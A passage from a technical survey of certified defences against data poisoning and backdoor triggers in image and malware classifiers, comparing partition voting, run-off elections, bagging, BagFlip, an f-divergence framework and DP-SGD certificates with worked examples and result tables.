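Suppose d = 4 and a part reaches three models that vote "malicious", the winner, and one that votes "benign", the rival. Poison in this part can switch three votes, which reduces the lead by 6. The fourth model already votes "benign", so poisoning it can't reduce the lead further. Without looking at the votes, the defender would have to assume a loss of 8. In general, a part whose d models include a votes for the winner and b for the rival can reduce the lead by at most d + a − b, because a model that votes for a third label can only add one vote to the rival. The defender calculates this bound for every part and adds up the r largest.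 If the total is no more than the lead, or the lead minus one when a tie would go to the rival, the prediction is safe against r insertions and deletions.

With d = 32, the largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST (from 77.12% to 80.17% at 300 changes), 3.87 on CIFAR10 (from 46.44% to 50.31% at 10) and 4.77 on GTSRB (from 30.19% to 34.96% at 15). Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. But the defender has to train 32 times as many models, each on as much data as before, so training takes about 32 times as much computation.

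### Run-off Election

Another improvement, which takes less computation, is to change how the models vote. In an ordinary vote with ten classes, models that choose neither of the two leading labels have no influence on which of them wins. But a neural network scores every class, so its scores also rank those two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these rankings in a second round. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two labels. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

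Suppose 100 DPA models classify a photograph, with 40 votes for "cat", 32 for "dog" and 28 for "deer". Ties go against "cat". The ordinary vote is safe against three changes, because switching four models from "cat" to "dog" would produce a 36–36 tie. If 20 of the 28 "deer" models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins a run-off by 60 votes to 40, and the attacker would need to switch ten models to reach a tie.

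The attacker has other options, and the certificate must cover all of them:

- Another label can overtake "dog" in the first round and then beat "cat" in the second. If "cat" would beat "deer" by 64 to 36, this takes 14 switched models.
- "Dog" and "deer" can both overtake "cat" in the first round, so that "cat" never reaches the run-off. This takes seven switched models, two to "dog" and five to "deer", for a count of 33, 34 and 33.

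The smallest successful attack needs seven changes, so the run-off is safe against six, which doubles the radius. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the smallest of these numbers always gives a valid certificate. For DPA, they use a short recursion to calculate how many changes are needed for two classes to overtake the predicted class, since each model that switches its vote from the predicted class to one of the two reduces one gap by two votes and the other by one.

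The second round requires no additional training, but the base models must be able to rank any two labels. It has no effect when there are only two labels, as in malware detection. It can also slightly reduce accuracy at small radii, because it lets models that misclassify the input influence the result.

The results on CIFAR10 with N = 250 show what each method adds. In "boosted DPA", which an anonymous reviewer suggested, the defender trains d models with different seeds on each partition and averages their scores. Here d = 16 for both boosted DPA and Finite Aggregation:

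| Method | Models trained | Certified accuracy at 10 changes | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 250 | 44.31% | 34.01% | 18.99% | 9.25% |
| DPA with run-off | 250 | 46.14% | 37.90% | 23.16% | 12.39% |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.52% | 37.56% | 21.99% | 11.09% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.33% | 40.71% | 26.38% | 14.64% |
| Boosted DPA | 4,000 | 45.45% | 36.41% | 21.93% | 11.82% |
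| Boosted DPA with run-off | 4,000 | 46.88% | 39.50% | 25.49% | 15.04% |

On one graphics processor, training took about 3 hours for the 250 DPA models and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation. DPA with a run-off therefore takes less time to train than Finite Aggregation without one, and at 20 changes or more it also performs slightly better.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain of over 27 points on CIFAR10 with 50 partitions and d = 32. At 20 changes, certified accuracy rose from 19.93% with Finite Aggregation to 47.61% with boosted DPA and a run-off. Almost all of the gain came from boosting, since boosted DPA reached 46.95% without the run-off. The result is also an outlier. Going from 16 to 32 models per partition added 21 points here, but less than one point in every GTSRB case.

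### Fixed bags

The defender can also get vote counts that are certain from overlapping bags, by drawing the bags once and recording which models trained on which examples. The record is a table with a row for each training example and a column for each model, with a mark wherever the model trained on the example. An attacker who modifies r examples picks r rows and may change the vote of every model marked in any of them. The prediction is safe if no choice of r rows affects enough models to overturn the vote.

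In DPA each training row is used by only one model, so r poisoned rows can affect at most r models. With overlapping bags, the defender has to find the r rows that together affect the most damaging set of models. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Solving it exactly can take a long time, but an upper bound on the damage is enough for a valid certificate.

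Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning*, apply this to an entire test set at once. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this certifies the accuracy on the test set without certifying any particular prediction. Ordinary certified accuracy allows the attacker a different set of r changes for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Wang, Levine and Feizi measured the difference for a single change to CIFAR10, using DPA with 50 partitions. The ordinary certified accuracy was 67.85%, but no single change could lower the accuracy on the whole test set below 68.79%.

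If the bags are random, a certificate that holds with certainty covers far fewer modified images than a probabilistic one. With 1,000 bags of 100 MNIST images, an image appears in 1.7 bags on average, but a few images appear in nine or more. An attacker who knows the bags can target the most-used images and, by a rough estimate, needs 70 to 80 of them to reach half the bags. The probabilistic certificate covers 406 modified images at the same bag size. It can cover more because it describes the vote over all possible bags, where every image is used equally often, and treats the 1,000 trained models only as a sample of that vote.

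A defender who wants certainty should therefore spread the images evenly across the bags. If no image appears in more than two of the 1,000 bags, an attacker needs at least 250 images to reach 500 bags. A record of which bags contain each image supports a guarantee only against modified images, unless a fixed rule, such as a hash, also determines which bags an inserted image would join.

### What any vote count has to pay

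All these certificates assume that an attacker controls a model's vote once the model has trained on a poisoned example, so tolerating a given number of poisoned examples requires a minimum number of models, even if they all agree on clean data.

Consider the number of models first. An attacker with r changes can poison one example in each of r different models. The remaining models must still outnumber the lost ones, so

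N − r > r, which means N ≥ 2r + 1.

A vote-counting certificate for r changes requires at least 2r + 1 models, so a certificate for 100 changes requires at least 201. Vote counting therefore can't certify a single model, and a defender who wants to avoid retraining has to reuse one ensemble of at least that size.

There is also a limit on how much data each model can see. Let sⱼ be the share of the training set that model j sees, and suppose the attacker picks r examples at random. The chance that model j has seen none of them is at most (1 − sⱼ)ʳ. The average of these chances over all the models is therefore the largest share of the ensemble that we can expect to survive. A certificate covers every possible choice of r examples, so more than half of the ensemble must survive the average choice too. If all the models see the same share s, this means

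(1 − s)ʳ > ½,

s < 1 − 2^(−1/r) ≈ ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69/r.

For r = 100, if the models train on equal shares of the data, each share can be at most about 0.69%, or 345 of the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs. Uneven shares don't help much. A minority of the models could train on all the data, since the defender can tolerate losing their votes, but the others would then have to train on even less.

Bagging is subject to the same limit and comes very close to it. If the vote share is exactly 1, the bagging certificate requires (1 − r/n)ᵏ > ½, so k/n can be at most about ln 2 / r. DPA gives each model 1/(2r + 1) of the data, or 249 photographs for r = 100. That is about 28% less than the limit, and the resulting certificate covers only insertions and deletions. To cover 100 modifications, DPA needs 401 partitions of about 125 photographs each.

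With the same amount of data per model, bagging therefore has the larger radius in theory. If each model is trained on 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images and all the models agree, DPA has 600 models and its certificate covers 299 insertions or 149 modifications. Bagging with 1,000 models covers 413 insertions or 406 modifications, but its certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Wang, Levine and Feizi nevertheless found that DPA did better in practice. On CIFAR10, DPA had a certified accuracy of more than 46% at ten poisoned examples and about 34% at 20, while the methods based on random bags had less than 40% and less than 25%. This comparison is fair if the attacker inserts examples. If the attacker modifies them instead, ten modifications count as 20 changes for DPA, so its certified accuracy is about 34%, compared with less than 40% for the random-bag methods, and it's unclear which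 is better.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The limits above apply to methods that count votes, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a similar limit for every possible defence. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learning algorithm needs m clean examples to classify an input x correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of n examples, no defence can tolerate more than n/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

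More precisely, m is the smallest number of examples with which some learner predicts the most likely label of x with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every learner, some attack reduces this probability to 1/c or less, where c is the number of classes, using on average at most a constant times n/m insertions and deletions. The attacker knows the true distribution of the data. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data, because a program that always answers "cat" would classify every cat correctly and be immune to poisoning.

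A simple case shows why m and the number of changes are linked. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs roughly m = 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen x. In a training set of n = 60,000, about n/m = 60 examples show x, and an attacker who controls those 60 controls all the evidence about its label.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for this memorisation task and two others. In one, each class has a single input, and the learner only has to match labels to inputs. In the other, the examples of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown centre, and x belongs to the class with the nearest centre. They also give a more general argument for the pattern. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two data distributions assign to the same event. A learner needs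 at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart, and an attacker who changes δ · n examples on average can make data from one look exactly like data from the other. So a task that needs more data to learn is proportionally easier to poison. This argument is not a proof for real image datasets.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It trains n/m models on partitions of m examples each, and if the models agree by a clear margin, it tolerates a number of changes proportional to n/m. But the constant could matter in practice. If a network needs 1,000 photographs to classify x, DPA on CIFAR10 has 50 partitions and tolerates at most about 25 changes. Another defence could tolerate several times as many without contradicting the conjecture.

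It also suggests that defenders should look for learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained the base models with AutoAugment, which automatically distorts images to produce additional training variants. On CIFAR10, the models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many partitions, and DPA tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, it tolerated more than three times as many. However, the improved models trained for longer, making 600 passes over their data on CIFAR10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, compared with 200 for the originals.

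Another experiment tested a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated more poisoning than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. This defence compared images by the directions of their edges, not by their pixels. Giving DPA a base learner that used the same edge features made it about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence. This fits the conjecture, which implies that a defence can beat DPA by a wide margin only if it uses a more data-efficient learner.

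Neither experiment tests the upper limit, because a better base learner would improve DPA's certificates even if the conjecture were false. A defence that far exceeded n/m on a task where m is known would seriously challenge the conjecture.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks, which are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs instead of changing one prediction. The conjecture treats each input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each, but a single poisoned dataset may not be able to damage all of them at once. Ordinary and collective certificates differ in the same way. The argument does not affect the conjecture's claim about a single input.

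### Comparing the training work

The number of models is a poor guide to the cost of an ensemble, because the models may be trained on very different amounts of data. In DPA, each example belongs to one partition, so one pass over all the partitions processes n examples however many models there are. Bagging processes N × k examples and Finite Aggregation d × n. For MNIST this gives:

| Method | Models | Examples per model | Examples processed in one pass |
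|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1,200 | 50 | 60,000 |
| DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 60,000 |
| Bagging, k = 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Bagging, k = 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 16 | 19,200 | 50 | 960,000 |

Bagging can therefore take more or less computation than DPA. With the default bag sizes of Jia and colleagues, it takes half as much as DPA on MNIST and ten times as much on CIFAR10.

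These counts leave out the fixed time needed to start each training run, which can take up most of the total when the partitions are small. Levine and Feizi measured 0.33 minutes per model for 1,200 MNIST partitions and 0.27 minutes for 3,000. Training the models one after another on one graphics processor would take about 6.6 hours for the 1,200 models and 13.5 hours for the 3,000, although both ensembles process 60,000 images per pass. On CIFAR10, going from 50 to 1,000 partitions raises the total from about 75 minutes to 5 hours.

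Once a DPA ensemble exists, the defender can use it to certify any number of further inputs without weakening the earlier certificates.

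## Bags combined with noise against triggers, 2022 to 2026

The certificates for bagging and partition voting don't cover triggers, because a trigger changes the input to every model, including those trained without poisoned examples. An attacker might switch all 1,000 votes by changing one pixel of the test image, without poisoning anything, and a model-agnostic certificate has to allow for this. Adding noise to the test input, as in randomized smoothing against evasion, limits the effect of such changes.

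BagFlip, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, combines bags with noise. To obtain one vote, the defender follows four steps:

1. Draw a bag of k training examples with replacement.
2. Go through the features of each drawn example, keeping each value with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with another possible value at random. If the attacker may change labels, treat the labels in the same way.
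3. Train a model on the noisy bag.
4. Add the same kind of noise to the test input and let the model classify it.

The defender repeats this N times and chooses the label with the most votes. Random replacement requires features with a limited number of values, so Zhang and colleagues reduced MNIST pixels and malware features to two values and CIFAR10 colour values to four. The attacker may change up to s features in each of up to r training examples, and up to s features of the test input.

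FeatFlip and RAB add noise to the whole training set, so their noise has to hide all r changed examples, while BagFlip's only has to hide those that end up in the bag. If the attacker changes 600 of the 60,000 MNIST images, a bag of 100 contains one of them on average.

### Grouping the outcomes

The certificate uses the Neyman-Pearson argument, which requires sorting all possible outcomes by how much likelier they are under attack than with clean data. An outcome here is a noisy bag together with a noisy test input. Zhang and colleagues group outcomes by two numbers:

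- c is the number of changed examples in the bag.
- t is the number of features in which the noisy data differs from the clean originals, minus the number in which it differs from the attacker's versions. A positive t means that the noisy data looks more like the attacker's.

Let γ be the probability that the noise changes a feature to one particular other value. Every outcome in a group is then (γ/ρ)ᵗ times as likely with clean data as under attack.

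For example, take black-or-white pixels with ρ = 0.8, so that γ = 0.2, and an attacker who changes one pixel per image. If the bag contains c changed images, the clean and poisoned data differ in c + 1 pixels, one in each changed image and one in the test image. The noise makes the data look most like the attacker's when it flips all of these pixels. With 600 changed images and bags of 100, the cases are:

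| Changed images in the bag | Probability | Pixels that differ | Probability of flipping all of them, with clean data | How much likelier the same outcome is under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 1 | 0.2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 37.0% | 2 | 0.04 | 16 times |
| 2 | 18.5% | 3 | 0.008 | 64 times |
| 3 | 6.1% | 4 | 0.0016 | 256 times |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 5 or more | 0.0003 or less | 1,024 times or more |

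In the worst case, the learner's few wrong votes fall on the outcomes whose probability rises most under attack. Working through the groups in that order, we find that with two classes the winning label needs a vote share above 0.956, or above 0.896 without the trigger. If a thousand models all vote for the same label, the lower confidence bound on its share is 0.993 at α = 0.001, so the defender could certify the prediction in both cases. Plain bagging with the same bag size can certify a prediction against at most 414 changed images, and it can't certify against the trigger.

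The number of groups grows as k²d, where d is the number of features, while the number of outcomes grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues calculate the group probabilities step by step, using the distribution of t for c − 1 changed examples to get the distribution for c. Because some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues use exact fractions of very large whole numbers.

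The calculation is still slow for large bags, so Zhang and colleagues drop all groups in which c exceeds a small limit κ. The defender subtracts the probability of the dropped groups from the winner's vote share and assumes that the winner gets no votes from them under attack. The resulting bound is never too high, and it is too low by at most δ, the probability of drawing more than κ changed examples. With bags of 150 and 0.5% of the data changed, κ = 6 gives δ of about 0.00001 and makes the calculation roughly 625 times faster. Zhang and colleagues allowed δ = 0.0001 in their experiments.

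They also derive a looser formula that shows what the radius depends on. Without a trigger and with two classes, the prediction is safe if

r < n log(4p(1 − p)) / (2ks(ρ − γ) log(γ/ρ)),

where p is the lower bound on the winner's share. With the settings above and unanimous models, this gives about 1,300 images for s = 1, compared with 406 for plain bagging. But the result shrinks in proportion to 1/s, so for s = 8 it is only about 160. The exact calculation doesn't fall that far. As s grows, its radius levels off close to the one that bagging would give for the same vote share.

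### Results without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip on MNIST with 1,000 models, bags of 100 and an attacker who changes one pixel per training image. With a confidence of 0.999 for the whole test set, certified accuracy was:

| Changed images | Bagging | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.54% | 93.62% | 90.72% |
| 300 | 66.84% | 75.95% | 73.94% |
| 600 | 0% | 27.73% | 46.20% |
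| 900 | 0% | 4.02% | 33.39% |
| 1,200 | 0% | 0% | 24.23% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 5.07% |

The noise lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point at ρ = 0.9 and four at ρ = 0.8. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues reduced the bag size for plain bagging to 80, which lowered its ordinary accuracy to 93.58%. Plain bagging's certified accuracy then rose to 71.11% at 300 images, still below BagFlip's 75.95% with ρ = 0.9, and remained zero at 600.

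If the attacker can rewrite the whole image, the noise can't hide the change and, on MNIST, only makes the models worse. At about 320 changed images, bagging certified 61.46% of the test images, compared with 56.65% for BagFlip at ρ = 0.9 and 39.21% at ρ = 0.8. Bagging overtook BagFlip at ρ = 0.8 once the attacker could change eight pixels per image.

On EMBER, ordinary accuracy fell from 82.65% with bagging to 79.17% with BagFlip at ρ = 0.95. When the attacker could change one feature in each of 1,200 programs, BagFlip certified 57.36% and bagging certified nothing. When the attacker could rewrite those programs completely, BagFlip certified 30.36% and, unlike on MNIST, still did better than bagging. Bagging with slightly smaller bags, chosen to match BagFlip's ordinary accuracy, certified 14.74% in both cases.

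Adding noise to the labels helps less. A label is a single value, so any change replaces it completely, and wrong labels make learning harder. Against an attacker who changes only labels, plain bagging did better than BagFlip on MNIST. BagFlip still beat the linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. On the full ten-class MNIST, BagFlip with ρ = 0.95 had an ordinary accuracy of 89.2%, compared with less than 60% for the linear method.

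### Results with a trigger

The next table compares BagFlip with FeatFlip and RAB on pairs of classes. The trigger may change one feature of the test image. In the comparison with FeatFlip, the attacker may change either one pixel or the label of each poisoned image. In the other comparisons, the attacker may change only one feature of each poisoned image. The last two columns give certified accuracy at the two poisoning amounts listed with each dataset.

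| Dataset and poisoning amounts | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Trigger only | Smaller amount | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7, 0.5% and 1% | FeatFlip | 98% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.95 | 97% | 81% | 60% | 0% |
| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | 97% | 72% | 46% | 4% |
| MNIST 0/1, 1.5% and 3% | RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
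| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.7 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR10 aeroplane/bird, 0.1% and 0.2% | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 | 73.1% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| | BagFlip, ρ = 0.7 | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

The FeatFlip and BagFlip figures are not directly comparable, because FeatFlip's come from the original experiment with 100 training images, whereas BagFlip used all 13,007. RAB's zeros result from how it measures distance. On MNIST 0/1, switching one pixel in each of 190 images (1.5%) already produces a change with a combined length of almost 14.

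Stronger noise helped on the CIFAR10 pair, although it lowered ordinary accuracy. With four colour levels and clean training data, the vote share must exceed 0.958 to cover a one-value trigger at ρ = 0.8, but only 0.929 at ρ = 0.7.

On the complete CIFAR10 dataset, BagFlip certified nothing against triggers, even with clean training data. On EMBER, its certified radius was almost zero. The vote shares required for certification help to explain these results. At ρ = 0.9, one of the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR10, certifying against a trigger that changes a single colour value requires a share above 0.981. They divided the failure probability among ten labels and 10,000 test images, so even 1,000 unanimous votes established a share of only 0.982, and one dissenting vote would have lost the certificate. On EMBER, with two values per feature and ρ = 0.95, the required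 share is 0.974, which is hard to reach with models that misclassify about a fifth of the programs.

### Training time and the lookup table

Training the 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours on one GPU, just under a minute per model. Zhang and colleagues report that the older methods take about as long, since adding noise to the data takes little time.

BagFlip's radius depends only on how many votes the two leading labels receive, so the defender can calculate it in advance for every possible pair of counts and store the results in a table. Certifying a new image then takes one pass through each of the 1,000 models and one lookup. Computing the table for MNIST took 2 hours on a single processor core with the relaxation and 85 hours without it. The table for bagging took 16 seconds, and RAB uses a formula instead of a table. FeatFlip would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for its table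 on the full MNIST dataset.

### Separate limits on examples, features, labels and the trigger

BagFlip measures a change by the number of altered features. If an attacker slightly brightens all 784 pixels of an image, BagFlip treats the image as completely replaced. It also uses the same noise for features and labels, so it cannot cover changed labels when pixels take two values and labels take ten.

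In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a framework without these restrictions. The defender again draws a bag and adds noise. For the features, the defender can choose Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, or random flips, and can flip the labels separately. The defender can also set the attacker's limits on examples, features, labels and the trigger independently, and measure a change by its Euclidean length, the sum of the pixel changes or the largest single pixel change.

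Rose and Oprea use f-divergences to avoid a new Neyman-Pearson calculation for every combination. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Here, P is the distribution of noisy data from the clean dataset, and P′ is the distribution from the poisoned one. The f-divergence between them is the average under P of f(P′/P), where P′/P is the ratio of the two probabilities and f is convex with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event.

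The votes are computed from the noisy data, so if the defender can show that the divergence between P and P′ is at most τ, the vote shares under attack must also lie within τ of the clean ones. The defender then finds the shares within this limit that give the winner the smallest lead. If that lead is still positive, the prediction is certified.

Calculating τ directly is impossible because P is a mixture over nᵏ bags. Rose and Oprea pair each clean bag with the poisoned bag drawn from the same positions. They prove that the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between paired bags. For the noise they use, the bound for a pair depends only on c, the number of changed examples in the bag, so the average has just k + 1 terms.

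### A worked example with Gaussian noise

Suppose the attacker may change each of r training images by a Euclidean length of up to ε and the test image by up to η, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both. A bag with c changed images, together with the test image, has moved by at most

u = √(cε² + η²) / σ

standard deviations. The total variation between two bell curves u standard deviations apart is 2Φ(u/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.

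Take r = 300 of the 60,000 MNIST images, k = 100 and ε = η = σ = 1. A length of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white.

| Changed images in the bag | Probability | Shift u | Total variation | Hockey-stick divergence, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 1.00 | 0.383 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 1.41 | 0.520 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 1.73 | 0.614 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.00 | 0.683 | 0.565 |
| Weighted average over all c | | | 0.447 | 0.267 |

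The attack can therefore lower the winner's vote share by at most 0.447. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the winner's clean share exceeds 0.947. Most of the 0.447 comes from the trigger, since the average would be 0.165 without it.

Total variation is a crude measure here because it doesn't account for how few votes the loser has to begin with. The hockey-stick divergences in the last column do account for this. For a chosen β ≥ 1, the divergence H is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under attack and β times its clean probability. The event that a model votes against the winner has clean probability 1 − p, so its probability under attack is at most β(1 − p) + H. With β = 2 and H = 0.267, this bound stays below ½ as long as p exceeds 0.884. Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences wherever they can calculate them, because the exact values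 for every β give the same certificate as the Neyman-Pearson argument.

With 1,000 unanimous models, RAB would need a noise level σ of about 7 to cover the same attack, on pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1.

The framework exactly reproduces the bagging certificate for modified examples and the BagFlip certificate. It also shows that BagFlip's certificate may be smaller than necessary. The calculation assumes a worst-case learner that receives the identities of the drawn training examples as well as their noisy versions. Real models don't receive the identities, so they may resist more poisoning than the certificate guarantees. For plain bagging, this extra information makes no difference if all training examples are distinct, because an example without noise can be identified from its contents.

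### Results of the 2026 framework

Rose and Oprea tested the framework with 10,000 models for MNIST and its 1/7 subset, and 1,000 for CIFAR10 and the aeroplane/bird pair. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker left the labels unchanged but could alter each poisoned image and the test image by a perturbation of length up to 1 on the MNIST datasets or 0.5 on the CIFAR10 datasets. On MNIST 1/7, RAB had no useful certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The new framework still certified more than 45% of the test images when 2% of the training images, about 260, were poisoned.

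Adding noise improves on plain bagging only when the attacker's changes are small. In experiments on MNIST without a trigger, with σ = 0.5 and bags of 100, the certificates were much larger than those from bagging when each image could change by at most 1 in length. When the limit was 2, they were nearly the same as those against an attacker who could replace the whole image. Bagging also had the highest accuracy when nothing was poisoned. Against large changes, the noise would have to be so strong that small bags without noise work better.

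Label noise again hurt performance. When each label had a 90% chance of keeping its value, the combined method beat plain bagging on the two-class datasets but did worse on the ten-class ones. On MNIST 1/7, strong noise on both features and labels gave certificates against changes to up to 3.5% of the training set.

Rose and Oprea list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation of their method. They reduced the time by training many small networks in parallel, and suggest that formulas for particular learners, like those for linear models and nearest neighbours, might avoid repeated training. They also say they don't yet understand well how a defender should divide protection between smaller bags and stronger noise.

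### Noise inside the training algorithm

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, gives another probabilistic certificate by adding the noise during training. It uses DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of individual examples. At each step, DP-SGD draws a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise. As a result, an attacker who alters one example can have only a small effect on the finished model.

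Privacy researchers already describe this effect with hockey-stick divergences and have software that combines the divergences of many training steps. The certificate adds Gaussian noise on the test image as one more step and calculates a single divergence for training and testing together. Unlike BagFlip and the framework of Rose and Oprea, it covers attackers who add or remove training examples. However, the defender must use DP-SGD, so the certificate isn't model-agnostic, and estimating the vote shares still requires training many models.

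The same paper also combines noise on the test image with Deep Partition Aggregation, which works with any learning algorithm. Each vote comes from a randomly chosen partition model and a freshly drawn noisy copy of the test image. If R of the N partitions contain changes, the divergence is at most

R/N + (1 − R/N)H,

where H is the divergence caused by the trigger alone. With N = 1,000, R = 50, a trigger of length 1 and σ = 1, the value of H for β = 2 is 0.191, and the bound is 0.231. A vote share of 0.87 is then enough for a certificate with two classes, compared with just over 0.55 if there is no trigger and no noise. As in ordinary DPA, 50 changed partitions may correspond to only 25 modified examples.

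This version adds no noise to the training data, so the models lose no accuracy from noisy training. They must still classify noisy test images, and the certificate remains probabilistic because the defender estimates the vote from a sample of noisy copies.

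## What the failure probability covers, and whether new predictions force retraining

Zhang and colleagues end the BagFlip paper by arguing for deterministic certificates. They write that probabilistic methods must retrain thousands of models after a fixed number of predictions, while deterministic methods can reuse their models for every prediction. They repeat the claim in the PECAN paper, granting that a statistical correction lets the defender reuse the models for a fixed number of predictions. But they say retraining becomes necessary again "after a short period", which makes probabilistic defences hard to deploy.

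This would be a serious drawback, since training 1,000 models for MNIST took them about 16 hours. The claim is right about deterministic methods. For probabilistic methods, whether it is right depends on what the defender wants the failure probability to cover and on how the inputs are chosen.

### One certificate or all of them

For one input chosen in advance, the chance that the trained models agree unusually often and produce too large a radius is at most α.

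If the defender certifies a million inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 1,000. A defender who accepts this error rate never has to retrain to certify new predictions. The errors may cluster, however, because the same models vote on every input, so an unlucky ensemble can be wrong about many similar inputs at once. In general, we can only guarantee that the chance of more than 1% of the certificates being wrong is at most 10%.

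A stricter defender wants all m certificates to hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by giving each input a failure probability of α/m. The probability that at least one certificate fails is then at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is α, whether or not the failures are related. This correction let Jia and colleagues use one ensemble for a whole test set.

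Both conventions appear in the literature. Zhang and colleagues applied the correction in most of their BagFlip experiments, with m equal to the size of the test set, but left it out when comparing BagFlip with RAB, which certifies each input separately.

Researchers who certify against evasion also reuse their random draws. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, applied the same 100,000 noise patterns to every CIFAR10 test image. This took about 10 seconds per image, compared with 32 seconds when they generated new noise each time.

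### What reuse costs

Neither of the two passages puts a figure on the cost of reuse, so the calculations below are our own, based on the bagging formula of Jia and colleagues. If all N models agree, the lower bound on the vote share is

p = (α/m)^(1/N).

We can continue the MNIST example with 60,000 training images, bags of 100, 1,000 models and α = 0.001. The table shows the bound and the certified radius for a unanimous vote and for a 90% vote:

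| Inputs covered together | Failure probability for each | Bound, 1,000 votes of 1,000 | Radius | Bound, 900 votes of 1,000 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.993 | 406 | 0.867 | 274 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.984 | 395 | 0.843 | 251 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.966 | 375 | 0.808 | 220 |

Covering a trillion inputs instead of one lowers the unanimous radius by 31 images, or about 8%. The reduction is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of m, the number of inputs, so each tenfold increase in m lowers the radius by only two or three images.

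Published results already include part of this reduction in radius. In the BagFlip paper's MNIST experiment, the certified accuracy of plain bagging falls to zero once the attacker changes more than 0.66% of the training images. A radius of 395 is 0.66% of the 60,000 images, while the one-input radius of 406 would be 0.68%. Zhang and colleagues also divide α among the ten labels. This lowers the two radii to 393 and 403, but only the first still rounds to 0.66%.

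The loss is larger for a 90% vote, at about 20% for a trillion inputs. With 1,000 models, the sampling error of a 90% share has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Lowering the failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵ means allowing for an error of about eight standard deviations instead of three. Inputs with a close vote can lose their certificates. The smallest vote share that gives a positive radius is about 55% for one input, just over 58% for 10,000 and about 63% for a trillion.

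The correction also matters more when the certificate requires a very high vote share, as it does against triggers. In the CIFAR10 case from the previous section, with 10,000 test images, one dissenting vote among 1,000 was enough to lose the certificate. If the defender certified only one input, the certificate would hold with up to four dissenting votes.

Training more models removes most of this loss. With 10,000 models, the number Rose and Oprea used for MNIST, the same CIFAR10 certificate for 10,000 inputs allows about 110 dissenting votes. In the bagging example, 5,000 unanimous models give a radius of 406 for each of a trillion inputs, the same radius that 1,000 give for a single input.

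### An endless stream of inputs

The defender doesn't even have to fix the number of inputs in advance. Instead of splitting α equally, the defender can give the first input α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12 and, in general, the i-th input

αᵢ = α / (i(i + 1)).

These probabilities never add up to more than α, however many inputs arrive, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. With 1,000 unanimous models, the radius is 405 for the first input, 385 for the 10,000th and 346 for the trillionth. It would reach zero only after about 10¹⁴⁹ inputs. The guarantee covers all the inputs together, as long as nobody chooses them by looking at the trained models.

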